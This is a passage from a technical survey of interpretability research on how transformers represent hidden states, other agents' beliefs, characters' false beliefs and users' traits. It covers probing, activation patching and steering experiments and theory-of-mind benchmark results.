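Here $\eta$ lists the probabilities of the hidden states before the observer sees action $x$, and $\eta'$ lists them for the next step. Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that an agent in one state does $x$ and moves to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For Ann's rude act, the numerator is (0.075, 0.275) and the denominator is 0.35, so the new probabilities are again 0.214 and 0.786.

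The example of Ann is too simple to show whether a network stores her mood or only a forecast of her next act. The chance that she is rude next is always 0.1 plus half the probability that she is angry, so the two carry the same information and a probe could not tell them apart. They would differ if Ann had a third mood, simmering, in which she is as polite as when calm but likely to turn angry soon. A calm Ann and a simmering Ann give the same forecast for the next act but different forecasts for later ones, so training can reward a network for separating them, as with the two women who walked past the café.

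### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in transformers, the type of network behind chatbots and Othello-GPT. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models. They then used linear regression to recover the exact belief state from the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and every layer adds to.

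One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three possible tokens. A belief state about it is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The regression found a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed almost the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared in the 80% of the data that the researchers held out of the regression. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

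Mess3 has the same weakness as the two-mood Ann, since its belief states match its next-token forecasts one to one. In the second process, different belief states can give the same forecast. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The forecast for the second bit is 50–50 whatever the first one was, but a predictor that did not retain the first bit could not predict the third. The researchers compared distances between belief states with distances between the corresponding activations. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 means that it explains all of the variation and 0 none. Distances between next-token forecasts gave only 0.31, so the transformer had kept distinctions that its next forecast did not need. The regression worked only with the activations of all layers together, because no single layer held the complete set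 of belief states.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of how transformers arrive at these representations. The Bayesian update for Ann goes through her acts one at a time, but a transformer processes many tokens in parallel. Its attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier tokens, carries out a partial version of the update that suits parallel processing.

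Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a transformer to represent the states of the smallest one, whether or not that model generated the data. If two of Ann's moods always led to the same behaviour, the smallest model would represent both with one state, and the network would not need to distinguish them to predict her behaviour.

### Two agents in a loop

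*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler version of the problem of tracking several agents at once. It used five processes that ran side by side without affecting one another. Each token stood for the combined output of all five, and nothing in the data revealed that there were five. A belief state covering every combination of hidden states would vary in 242 dimensions, whereas five separate belief states need only 10. The trained transformer used about 11, and transformers with ample room for all 242 also tended to represent the processes separately. When added noise made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still began with about 10 dimensions and expanded only later in training.

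The agents in *Beliefs in Feedback*, by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), respond to each other. Each agent is a transducer, a small automaton with a hidden state, which takes an input and produces an output. For an agent $T$, the quantity

$$T^{(y\mid x)}_{r\to r'}=\Pr(y,\,r'\mid x,\,r)$$

is the probability that, in state $r$ and with input $x$, it does $y$ and moves to state $r'$. The output of one agent is the input of the other. If Ann is rude, Ben is more likely to become angry, and his reply then affects her. A transformer observes the joint record of what both of them do and learns to predict the next pair of actions.

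It might seem that the observer must now consider every combination of moods. But if the observer sees everything that passes between Ann and Ben, this isn't necessary. Ben affects Ann only through what he does, which is on record. Once the observer has taken his actions into account, further guesses about his mood say nothing more about hers. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that, if the two hidden states start out uncorrelated, the joint belief state always remains a product of two parts:

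$$\eta^{R,S,X}_t=\eta^{R}_t\otimes\eta^{S,X}_t.$$

The first part is about Ann's hidden state $R$. The second is about Ben's hidden state $S$ together with his latest action $X$, which he has already chosen but will appear only in the next pair. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the probability of any combination of $R$, $S$ and $X$ is the product of the two parts' probabilities.

Tracking the agents separately takes fewer dimensions. Suppose each agent has three hidden states and Ben has two possible actions. The joint belief state covers 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and because their probabilities add up to one, it has 17 free dimensions. In the factored form, Ann's part has three probabilities, two of them free, and Ben's part has 3 × 2 = 6, five of them free, for a total of 7 dimensions.

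### Decoding and editing beliefs about each agent

Ehrlich and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream on sequences of eight tokens. In the main experiment, one agent was a version of Mess3 that reacts to its input, and the other came from a two-state family called fractal2. By the end of training, the network's predictions were within a few thousandths of a nat of the best possible. Linear probes on its last layer recovered the belief state about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992 on sequences not used to fit them.

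That number is less impressive than it looks, because with the two agents' roles swapped, probes on the network reached at least 0.83 before any training. The sequences are short and have few possible tokens, so even random activations carry a lot of information about what has just happened, and the belief state depends mostly on that. The improvement with training is better evidence. Across several training runs of both arrangements, the unexplained variation fell by a factor of between 40 and 280. Probes for belief states taken from the wrong sequence failed throughout.

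To test whether the network uses these representations, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from another sequence. For example, suppose Ann has just been rude in one sequence, so the correct probability of her acting rudely next is 0.493. In another sequence she has been polite, and the probability is 0.273. If the researchers move only the belief about Ann from the second sequence into the first, the forecast for Ann should change to 0.273, while Ben's action should stay as likely as before. An ideal observer who changed only its belief about Ann would make the same forecasts, and the researchers could calculate them exactly.

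They measured how far the network's forecast was from this target with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The fraction of the gap that the edit closed is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{edited forecast}\,\|\,\text{target})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original forecast}\,\|\,\text{target})}.$$

The edits closed about 98% of the gap on average. Moving a belief only halfway towards its new value produced a forecast at least 16 times closer to the correct intermediate forecast than to either extreme. The network had therefore not just memorised a forecast for each belief state that occurs in training.

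This result depended on which directions in the activations were changed. The researchers chose them by fitting a second regression, from belief states to activations. They did not reverse the successful probe because probes sometimes relied on minor patterns that correlated with the belief state but had little effect on the output. The board-game models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* showed the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses.

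The researchers also made the edits after the last layer and at the last position in the sequence, when the only step left was to convert activations into probabilities. The experiment shows that this conversion depends on the encoded beliefs, but it can't show that the network uses its current belief about Ann to work out its next one, as the observer did in the worked example. For a Mess3 agent, the belief can also be calculated from the forecast, as noted earlier, so an edit to one is hard to distinguish from an edit to the other.

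Tracking agents separately saves dimensions, and the saving grows quickly with the number of agents. In another experiment, between two and five Mess3 agents passed messages round a circle, as in the game of telephone. With five agents, the joint belief state has up to 59,048 dimensions and the factored form has up to 40. Because these are upper limits, the researchers counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations and in the ideal belief states. For three or more agents, the networks matched the factored form to within one dimension. The joint form would have needed 19 dimensions for three agents and 124 for five.

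### When the separation breaks down

Some agents were hard to edit. The researchers replaced fractal2 with another two-state process, the simple nonunifilar source, and tried both arrangements of the loop. In one, the edits closed 74% of the gap for the Mess3 agent and 90% for the other agent. In the reverse arrangement, edits to the new agent closed 69%, but edits to its Mess3 partner gave −41%, meaning the forecast ended up further from the target than it was without the edit. A variant of the edit designed not to disturb the other agent's representation raised this to only 14%. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why these loops behave differently. Overlap between the two representations doesn't explain it, because overlap was also substantial in loops where editing worked.

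Missing observations cause a more general problem. If the observer sees Ann's actions but not Ben's, and Ann suddenly turns rude, she may have been angry all along or Ben may have just insulted her. The more likely one explanation is, the less the observer needs the other. Separate belief states for Ann and Ben can't express this dependence, so the observer has to track combinations of their moods again. The observer therefore needs a more complicated belief state even though it has less information, a loss of detail that engineers call coarse-graining.

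The researchers demonstrated this with two agents that had five hidden states each. An ideal observer of both agents needed 8 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in its belief states, while an observer of only one agent needed about 22. Transformers showed the same tendency less clearly, using 16 dimensions on average when they received both agents' actions and 27 or 28 when they received only one agent's. The one-agent number was larger in all ten comparisons, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation.

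Records of real people are nearly always incomplete in this way. A transcript leaves out glances, gestures and whatever someone read on her phone before the meeting. A network trained on transcripts may therefore predict better by mixing its information about different people, so a cleanly separate representation of each speaker would be more surprising there than in these experiments.

### From automata to people

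Even a clean separation would not show that the data came from agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of data can be written as two transducers in a feedback loop. The proof starts from the ordinary rules of probability, which allow anyone to build up the joint record one item at a time:

$$p(x_{1:L},\,y_{1:L})=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(y_t\mid\text{past})\;p(x_t\mid y_t,\,\text{past}).$$

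The first factor becomes one "agent", which produces $y_t$ in response to the past, and the second becomes the other. This step works equally well when the streams come from things without minds, such as the daily rainfall in two towns. The researchers accept that their theory does not settle where one agent ends and another begins, and say that the dimension count shows only when a particular division is economical. But an economical division does not imply agency. A boiler and its thermostat form a compact feedback loop, and a transformer could learn to track each separately.

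These automata are much simpler than people. They have between two and five hidden states and choose from two or three actions. Their states also don't represent anything in the world. "Angry" in the worked example is just a label for a state in which rude acts are more likely, and Ann has no beliefs that could be true or false. ToMnet's agents were also simple, but they could be wrong about where an object was. To represent Noor's mistake about the milk, a network would need a hidden variable whose content can differ from the facts, and the transducer experiments include no such variable.

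These results also provide little evidence about whether representations are shared across people. The network stores its belief about each agent in a largely separate part of its activations, which makes it possible to edit one without changing the other. This is equally consistent with a network that has a separate code for every individual and one that represents Ann's anger and Ben's anger in the same way. The published tests used new sequences from the same pairs of agents, so it is still unknown whether the representations transfer to new agents.

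Other studies have taken some of the steps that are missing here. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (*Emergent temporal abstractions*, 2025) trained a transformer on the behaviour of agents pursuing goals in a grid world, without labels for what they were trying to do. Linear probes could recover the agents' current subgoals from the transformer's activations. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on records of poker hands, where the hidden information is mainly the cards. Its activations contained information that correlated with theoretical belief states, although extracting it mostly required nonlinear probes.

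Large language models can also form belief states about a process that is new to them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which the researchers designed for the study, without training the models further. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers inserted a different belief state, the models' predictions shifted to match. For two of the four families of process, the activations contained clearly more information about the belief state than the exact next-letter probabilities did. The researchers could not establish whether this extra information affects predictions beyond the next letter, as belief states are supposed to do.

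Ordinary text is much harder to study, since nobody knows which hidden states produced it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity forms a triangle or a similar shape, as the belief states of Mess3 do. The search found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, for at least some of the text. None of the randomly assembled comparison groups passed this test. Only one of the five also responded well to steering, and it seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. The other candidates appeared to concern grammar and style. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

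## How language models track what characters believe

Much of the research on beliefs in language models uses short stories like the one about Noor, the barista whose coworker swaps her oat milk for almond milk. Stories are easier to study than ordinary text because the writer decides what each character sees and therefore what the character should believe.

A network that reads this story could represent two beliefs about the milk, Noor's and the reader's. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, found that linear probes could decode both kinds of belief from a language model's activations. Editing the activations that carried these beliefs greatly changed how well the model answered theory-of-mind questions. The findings extended to questions that required a different kind of inference, such as predicting what a character will do.

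Bortoletto and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that larger and fine-tuned models had better representations of characters' beliefs. Control tasks suggested that the probes were not just exploiting accidental patterns. However, rewording the prompt could make these representations worse even when the story stayed the same. Steering corrected some wrong answers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) mention in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that the same study could decode the reader's belief from the earliest layers, but the character's only at intermediate depth. This order is plausible because the reader's belief is just what the story says happened, while Noor's depends on what she saw.

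In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) concluded instead that the early layers encode most of the information about mental states. They ran a language model on dialogues in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood, copied the activations from one layer into a second copy of the same model, and asked the second copy what each speaker believed, wanted and intended. With activations from layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, it answered 25 to 28% of the belief questions correctly, compared with 6 to 9% for layer 24. But activations in early layers are still close to the words themselves, so the second copy may simply have inferred the mental states from the dialogue. The paper also illustrates how a model can infer a mental state without using it. When asked directly, the model answers that its partner wants firewood, but when told only to continue the negotiation, it offers water.

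### The dispute over test scores

Researchers disagree about what it means when a language model correctly answers questions about what a character believes, a dispute summarised by Steele and colleagues. Kosinski (2024) reported that models in the GPT family solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, and argued that the ability had emerged from language modelling, which is close to the hypothesis at issue here. Ullman (2023) then altered the tasks in ways that would not change a person's answer, and the models' performance collapsed. Shapira and colleagues (2024) found similar weaknesses in a broader set of stress tests. Ullman and Shapira's group both took these failures as a sign that the models relied on shortcuts, such as familiar features of the standard test.

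There is also newer evidence that models do track beliefs. Trott and colleagues (2026) tested 41 openly available models from five families and found that larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. Test scores alone can't show whether a model tracks beliefs, because a model that uses a shortcut can give the same answers. It helps to find out how a model arrives at its answers.

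### Following one story through a model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account so far in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote simple two-character stories from a template and studied three language models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. The model must answer questions such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The right answer is coffee. If asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "unknown".

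As the model reads, it gives each important word an ordering identifier, a pattern of activity that marks the word as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer and coffee are the first and second contents. The identifier depends only on the order in which the words appear, so Carla would be the first character if the story began with her.

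The model then uses these identifiers to retrieve information, which the researchers call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, where one half stays with the coat and the owner takes the other half to reclaim it later. In the model, the half that stays is the address, the half that travels is the pointer, and the coat is the payload, the information being retrieved. The attention mechanism matches a pointer to its address because the two produce a high score when compared.

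The model uses two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla and the cup. At the word "coffee", it has stored the identifiers "second character" and "second object" as an address, together with the payload "second contents". Because the question mentions Carla and the cup, both identifiers are also copied to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". In the binding lookback, attention matches these copies with the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second contents", which is a reference to the answer but not the answer itself. In the answer lookback, "second contents" becomes the pointer, matches its own address at "coffee", and retrieves the word.

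Prakash and colleagues suggest that language models use this roundabout method because they process a story before they receive the question. It is therefore useful to store information with an address and retrieve it only if later text requires it.

To test the account, the researchers copied the activations at the final colon of a second story into the coffee story. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, so the answer is tea. If the copied activations contain the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If they contain only the reference "first contents", the model should look up the first contents in the coffee story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The model output "beer" with activations from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" with activations from layer 56 onwards. The answer "beer"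 is difficult to explain without something like an ordering identifier.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the order of the original story's two sentences. They then replaced the activations at "beer" in the original story with those at "beer" in the reordered story, and did the same for "coffee". The model's answer changed from coffee to beer, even though only the position of the words differed. The table lists these and other interventions on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, including some from an earlier version of the paper by Prakash and colleagues.

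| Activations replaced | Layers where this worked | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with the drink words held fixed | 20–34 | coffee to beer |
| Drink words | 33–38 | coffee to beer |
| Final colon | 34–52 | coffee to beer |
| Final colon | 56 onwards | coffee to tea |
| Sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 | "unknown" to the drink |
| Question and answer words | after 31 | "unknown" to the drink |
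| Both of the last two | 10 onwards | "unknown" to the drink |

The identifiers don't depend on characters' names, so the model stores what Bob and Carla know in the same format and retrieves either with the same operation. This is a limited form of sharing representations across people, because the identifiers encode little about a character beyond her place in the story.

The binding and answer lookbacks may be a general method for tracking who did what to which object, rather than specific to beliefs. In these stories, Carla either knows what a container holds or has no idea, and she never believes anything false. The question "What did Carla put in the cup?" would have the same answer as a question about what she believes the cup holds, and the two lookbacks could supply it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM, a separate set of theory-of-mind stories.

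### What one character can see

The last three rows of the table are more directly about what characters know. They come from stories with an added sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob should then know what is in Carla's cup, although he didn't fill it. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates a visibility identifier encoding who is watching whom when it processes this sentence, and a third lookback uses that identifier when the question arrives.

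In the original story, one character can't see the other, so the answer to the question about the drink is "unknown". The researchers replaced the activations at the visibility sentence with those from a story in which she can. Up to layer 23, this made the model name the drink. Replacing the activations at the question and answer words worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither replacement worked alone, but making both together worked from layer 10 onwards. This is what we would expect if the model retrieves information by matching two markers, one at the visibility sentence and one at the question and answer words. In the layers between, each replacement on its own changes only one marker, so the two no longer match.

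The researchers understand this third lookback least, although it is the part of the mechanism that most resembles reasoning about knowledge. They could not determine what it retrieves, but they speculate that it is the observed character's ordering identifier, which the model could use to look up what that character did.

### Belief and reality in the same slot

Steele and colleagues studied stories in which a belief can be false. Some state the belief outright: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In others the model has to infer it. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. Both colours appear in the text, so a model can't succeed by copying the only colour mentioned. The order of events varies at random, so repeating the last colour doesn't work either.

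Three models with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) failed the second kind of story or solved it unreliably. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task regardless of the order, and the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. These results suggest that success doesn't always come from simple shortcuts, at least not the two that the design removes.

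The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where a model stores the colour. This method leaves the model unchanged and learns a small set of directions in its activations. Copying the activations along these directions from one story into another makes the model answer with the first story's colour. The researchers call this part of the activations a value slot. In models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), a slot found with stated beliefs kept 74 to 97% of its original effect when used on inferred ones, or the reverse. Models therefore seem to store stated and inferred beliefs in largely the same way.

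The models still fill the slot in different ways for stated and inferred beliefs. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the inferred belief changed in about 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about what a character saw left a stated belief unchanged in 95 to 100% of cases. The researchers suggest that a lookback like the one in the Bob and Carla stories fills the slot for inferred beliefs, but they did not locate that step inside the models.

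The slot does not distinguish belief from reality. Directions learned from questions about Anna's belief had 87 to 95% of their full effect on answers to questions about the actual cup. Yet a linear probe on the colour words perfectly identified whether a colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. The activations therefore contained that information, but the directions that controlled the colour of the answer did not.

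The distinction appears instead at the end of the query, where a second set of directions selects which colour the model reads out. Steele and colleagues call this a router. To test it, they took part of the model's activations from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object, in a third colour, and copied them into the last word of a query that the model would otherwise answer with the cup's real colour. In every case, the model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the third colour. The copied activations had switched the model from reporting reality to reporting belief, without carrying over the colour from the other sentence. A similar router selects the real colour, and the two routers are nearly independent.

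Removing the routers confirmed that the models use them. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions instead had almost no effect. In Noor's story, this would mean the model stores "oat" and "almond" in the same format and uses the wording of the question to choose between them.

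The experiments used models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, a small number of sentence templates and one-word answers. One secondary check of the router method failed on the Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the accuracy requirements on only one of five story samples, while results for the 14-billion-parameter version held on all five. No task required the models to predict what a character would do because of her belief.

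### Paintings, yesterdays and hypotheticals

Like beliefs, paintings and past states can differ from present reality. A cup that is blue on the table may be green in a painting, or may have been green yesterday. In the companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether language models treat beliefs differently from these other cases, using three models of about 3 billion parameters from unrelated families.

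The researchers learned a router from one type of sentence, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green," and applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings and sentences about the past. They measured its success with a transfer index:

$$I=\frac{f_{\text{other}}-f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{same}}-f_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that the intervention changes, measured on other types of sentence, with random directions, and on the same type of sentence. If random directions change 35% of answers, and the router changes 83% on other types and 100% on its own type, then $I$ is (0.83 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.74. The researchers set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. The index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B.

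Some differences remained between types of sentence. For example, beliefs resembled reported speech more than they resembled paintings. But the models separated beliefs from hypotheticals no more sharply than they separated other classes. The way a model infers a value also seems to carry over from beliefs to paintings, though this result comes from a single model. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions learned from inferred beliefs kept over 99% of their effect when applied to colours that the model had to infer about a painting.

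The mechanism found so far keeps several versions of the world separate. "What Anna believes" is one such version, but the mechanism is not specific to minds. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed something similar for human language in his theory of mental spaces, in which one operation produces beliefs, pictures and hypotheticals. A general mechanism can still represent a belief, but what makes the representation one of a belief must come from its contents and how it is used.

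A belief differs from a painting in at least three ways that a model could represent. It changes with what the person sees, it combines with what she wants to affect what she does, and it depends on how she thinks of things. For example, someone who believes that Clark Kent is in the room need not believe that Superman is, although they are the same man. The experiments on Carol's beliefs show that models are sensitive to the first difference. Steele and colleagues say they did not test the third, which linguists call referential opacity.

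Another result from the companion paper suggests that predicting behaviour needs its own test. The researchers added a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on the directions that controlled the reported colour always changed that colour and never changed who received the object. A different set of directions controlled the recipient. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. If beliefs work the same way, an intervention could change a model's answer about what Carol thinks without changing its prediction of her behaviour. If both tasks used a shared representation, intervening on it would have to change both.

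In the paper, steering Qwen2.5-3B along the average difference between "painting" and "reality" activations changed 48% of its answers. This is within the range for 20 random directions of equal strength, which changed between 16 and 58%. Only learned directions did clearly better than chance. Experiments that steer along average differences therefore need many random directions for comparison.

### When belief heads appear in training

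If prediction produces these mechanisms, they should emerge during pretraining. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in models whose developers had released copies saved at many stages of training. The researchers set the goals, and an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.7 generated the hypotheses and ran the experiments.

The test sets a false belief against a fact that the model has learned. The prompt may state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. The model then has to complete either "In reality, the final is held in" or "James thinks the final is held in". The system searched for the attention heads that mattered most for each. (Attention heads are the separate units that make up the attention mechanism in each layer.)

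In Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, switching off one attention head in an early layer reduced accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34% and left accuracy on reality at 71%. Switching off three later heads reduced accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. General language ability hardly changed in either case, and switching off random heads had little effect. The system found comparable heads in OLMo and Qwen models, although in larger models reporting reality depended on many more heads.

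Pythia-1B was already good at reporting the stated belief by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Its ability to report reality in spite of that belief developed later and more gradually. Over the same period, switching off the corresponding heads hurt its performance more and more. The model had trained only on predicting text at this stage, so nobody had taught it to separate what James thinks from what is true.

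This is direct evidence that prediction can produce the heads, but it is less clear that the early one represents a belief. The prompt states that James believes the final is in Los Angeles. A model could answer correctly by copying "Los Angeles" from that sentence, because the only alternative in the test, New Jersey, does not appear in the prompt. Copying would also explain why accuracy on James's belief reached 100% when the later heads were turned off, if those heads normally bring in the competing fact. The later ability can't come from copying, because the right answer is not in the text, but it depends more on knowing about the World Cup than about James. Running the stories about Carol on the same series of training copies would better test when belief attribution appears.

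The commercial models in the study did surprisingly badly on questions about the stated belief. GPT-5.4 got only 49.3% of them right, though it answered the questions about reality perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 54.9% on the belief questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.3%. The tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 99.8%, but the comparison isn't fair, because the small models only had to assign a higher probability to the right completion, while the commercial ones took a multiple-choice stress test. Still, the low scores are hard to reconcile with the perfect results of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 on the stories about Carol. They suggest that success depends heavily on the format of the question, or on whether the false belief contradicts something the model has learned about the real world.

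### Beliefs about beliefs

People also have beliefs about other people's beliefs. "Where does Ann think the keys are?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the keys are?" is a second-order one. Steele and colleagues found preliminary signs that models handle second-order questions by extending the mechanism they use for first-order ones. The nested belief used the same value slot but had its own router. The researchers tested each of these findings on only one model.

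A question with many layers may be easier than it looks, however. Suppose Ann and Ben both watch someone put the keys in a drawer. A model can answer the second-order question by recalling that one event, without distinguishing Ann's view from Ben's. Now suppose that Ben leaves and Ann moves the keys to a shelf. Ann's own belief depends on the second event, but her belief about Ben's belief still depends on the first. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, turned this difference into a measure called effective order. For a question about a chain of $k$ people, they find the latest event that settles each part of the chain, starting with the first person alone, then the first two, and so on. If $s_j$ is the event that settles the first $j$ people, the effective order is the number of different events:

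$$r=|\{s_1,\dots,s_k\}|\le k.$$

In the first version of the keys story, $r$ is 1, and in the second it is 2. Only the second requires the model to distinguish the two perspectives.

You et al. then examined the hardest questions in three existing tests. Only 36.2% of those in ToMi had an effective order as high as their labelled order. The figure was 6.6% for ExploreToM and 2.5% for Hi-ToM, whose hardest questions are nominally fourth-order. In 85% of those Hi-ToM questions, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question about fewer people or the object's actual location. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about nested beliefs, as critics had suspected.

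The researchers built a new test, HopToM, in which every layer of a question depends on a different event. They gave it to four recent models and asked them to answer directly. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
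| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Three of the models score well below perfect even at first order. These stories contain many changes, so a model has to find the last one that a character knows about. Two models' scores rise slightly at fifth order, which may come from another shortcut. The deepest layer always depends on an early event, so a model that names an early location may be right by luck.

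People did badly too, answering 33.3% of these questions correctly in a small pilot with three stories they could not reread. They got 6.7% right at fourth order, compared with 41.7% on control questions that could be answered in a simpler way. Adults have theory of mind, so a low score at fourth order does not show that a model lacks it. Remembering the story and keeping careful track of who believes what probably matter a great deal at this depth, for both people and models.

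You et al. found that a model often went wrong by retrieving evidence for a shorter chain than the question asked about, such as what Ann thinks instead of what Ann thinks Ben thinks. They then divided the work between a model and an ordinary computer program. The model converted the story into a list of who saw each event and who knew about it, which the program used to answer the questions. On the written narratives in the test, GPT-6 Sol got 42% of fourth-order and 44% of fifth-order questions right when it wrote out its reasoning. With the program, accuracy rose to 76% and 90%. The model could usually extract who had seen what from the story, so much of the difficulty lies in combining the perspectives.

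## How chat models represent the person they are talking to

Unlike Noor, the user of a chat model is a real person, and the conversation may reveal little about them. The model can still reply better if it infers what the user knows and wants. Researchers call these inferences a user model.

Most studies of user models concern gender, age, education and other lasting traits, which aren't mental states. A few also cover the user's intentions, emotions or trust. All of these studies use models that were trained further as assistants after pretraining, so the models' representations of users may not come from predicting text alone.

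### Decoding and changing what a model assumes

*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, found directions in the activations of several openly available chatbots that correspond to the user's inferred gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. Steering along these directions changed the style and content of the replies. In 2024 the same group had built a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot had inferred about them and let them change it. The steering results are better evidence that the models represent these four attributes than high probe scores are, because Garg nearly matched such scores by counting short runs of text.

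If a model infers a user's attributes incorrectly, a probe trained on the user's real attributes will learn the wrong thing. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for what the model assumes by asking it questions whose answers depend on the attribute. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that she lives in Japan. The researchers call such an assumption a revealed belief.

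They then fine-tuned a copy of the model as a decoder, which receives the activations from a conversation and answers questions about them in plain language, such as which country the model has inferred the user lives in. Each synthetic training example paired a short description of a user, such as someone who exercises a few times a month, with a request where that fact matters.

The researchers tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answer matched the participant's gender in 61% of cases and the model's revealed belief in 73%. When asked directly, the model gave the correct gender in 56% of cases. The decoder seems to pick up the model's own inference, including its mistakes.

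However, a revealed belief also depends on the request. When the researchers asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that worked for gender on PRISM, one for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and one for the user's obituary. They found none that worked for the other attributes or for the larger Llama model.

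Choi and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information the decoder reads by adjusting the model's activations until the decoder predicted a different attribute. With a decoder that read every layer, the model's behaviour usually changed to match. A decoder that read a single middle layer was about as accurate, but adjusting activations to change its prediction affected the model's behaviour much less. They also increased the activations of 14 neurons that they had linked to France. The model became more likely to describe the user as French, and the decoders' predictions changed too, although the decoders had not been trained on such edits.

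### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained a single representation for both reading and editing. After a conversation, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user. Each question came in at least four versions with the answers in different positions, so that a preference for, say, option A averaged out. This gave a probability for each answer, which they call the model's belief about the user and did not check against the real person.

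The questions cover 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The others are intent (benign or adversarial), emotional state, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, interaction style, complexity of reasoning, preferred kind of evidence, and whether the user wants truth, confirmation or persuasion. Intent and emotional state are clearly mental states, while several of the others are closer to habits.

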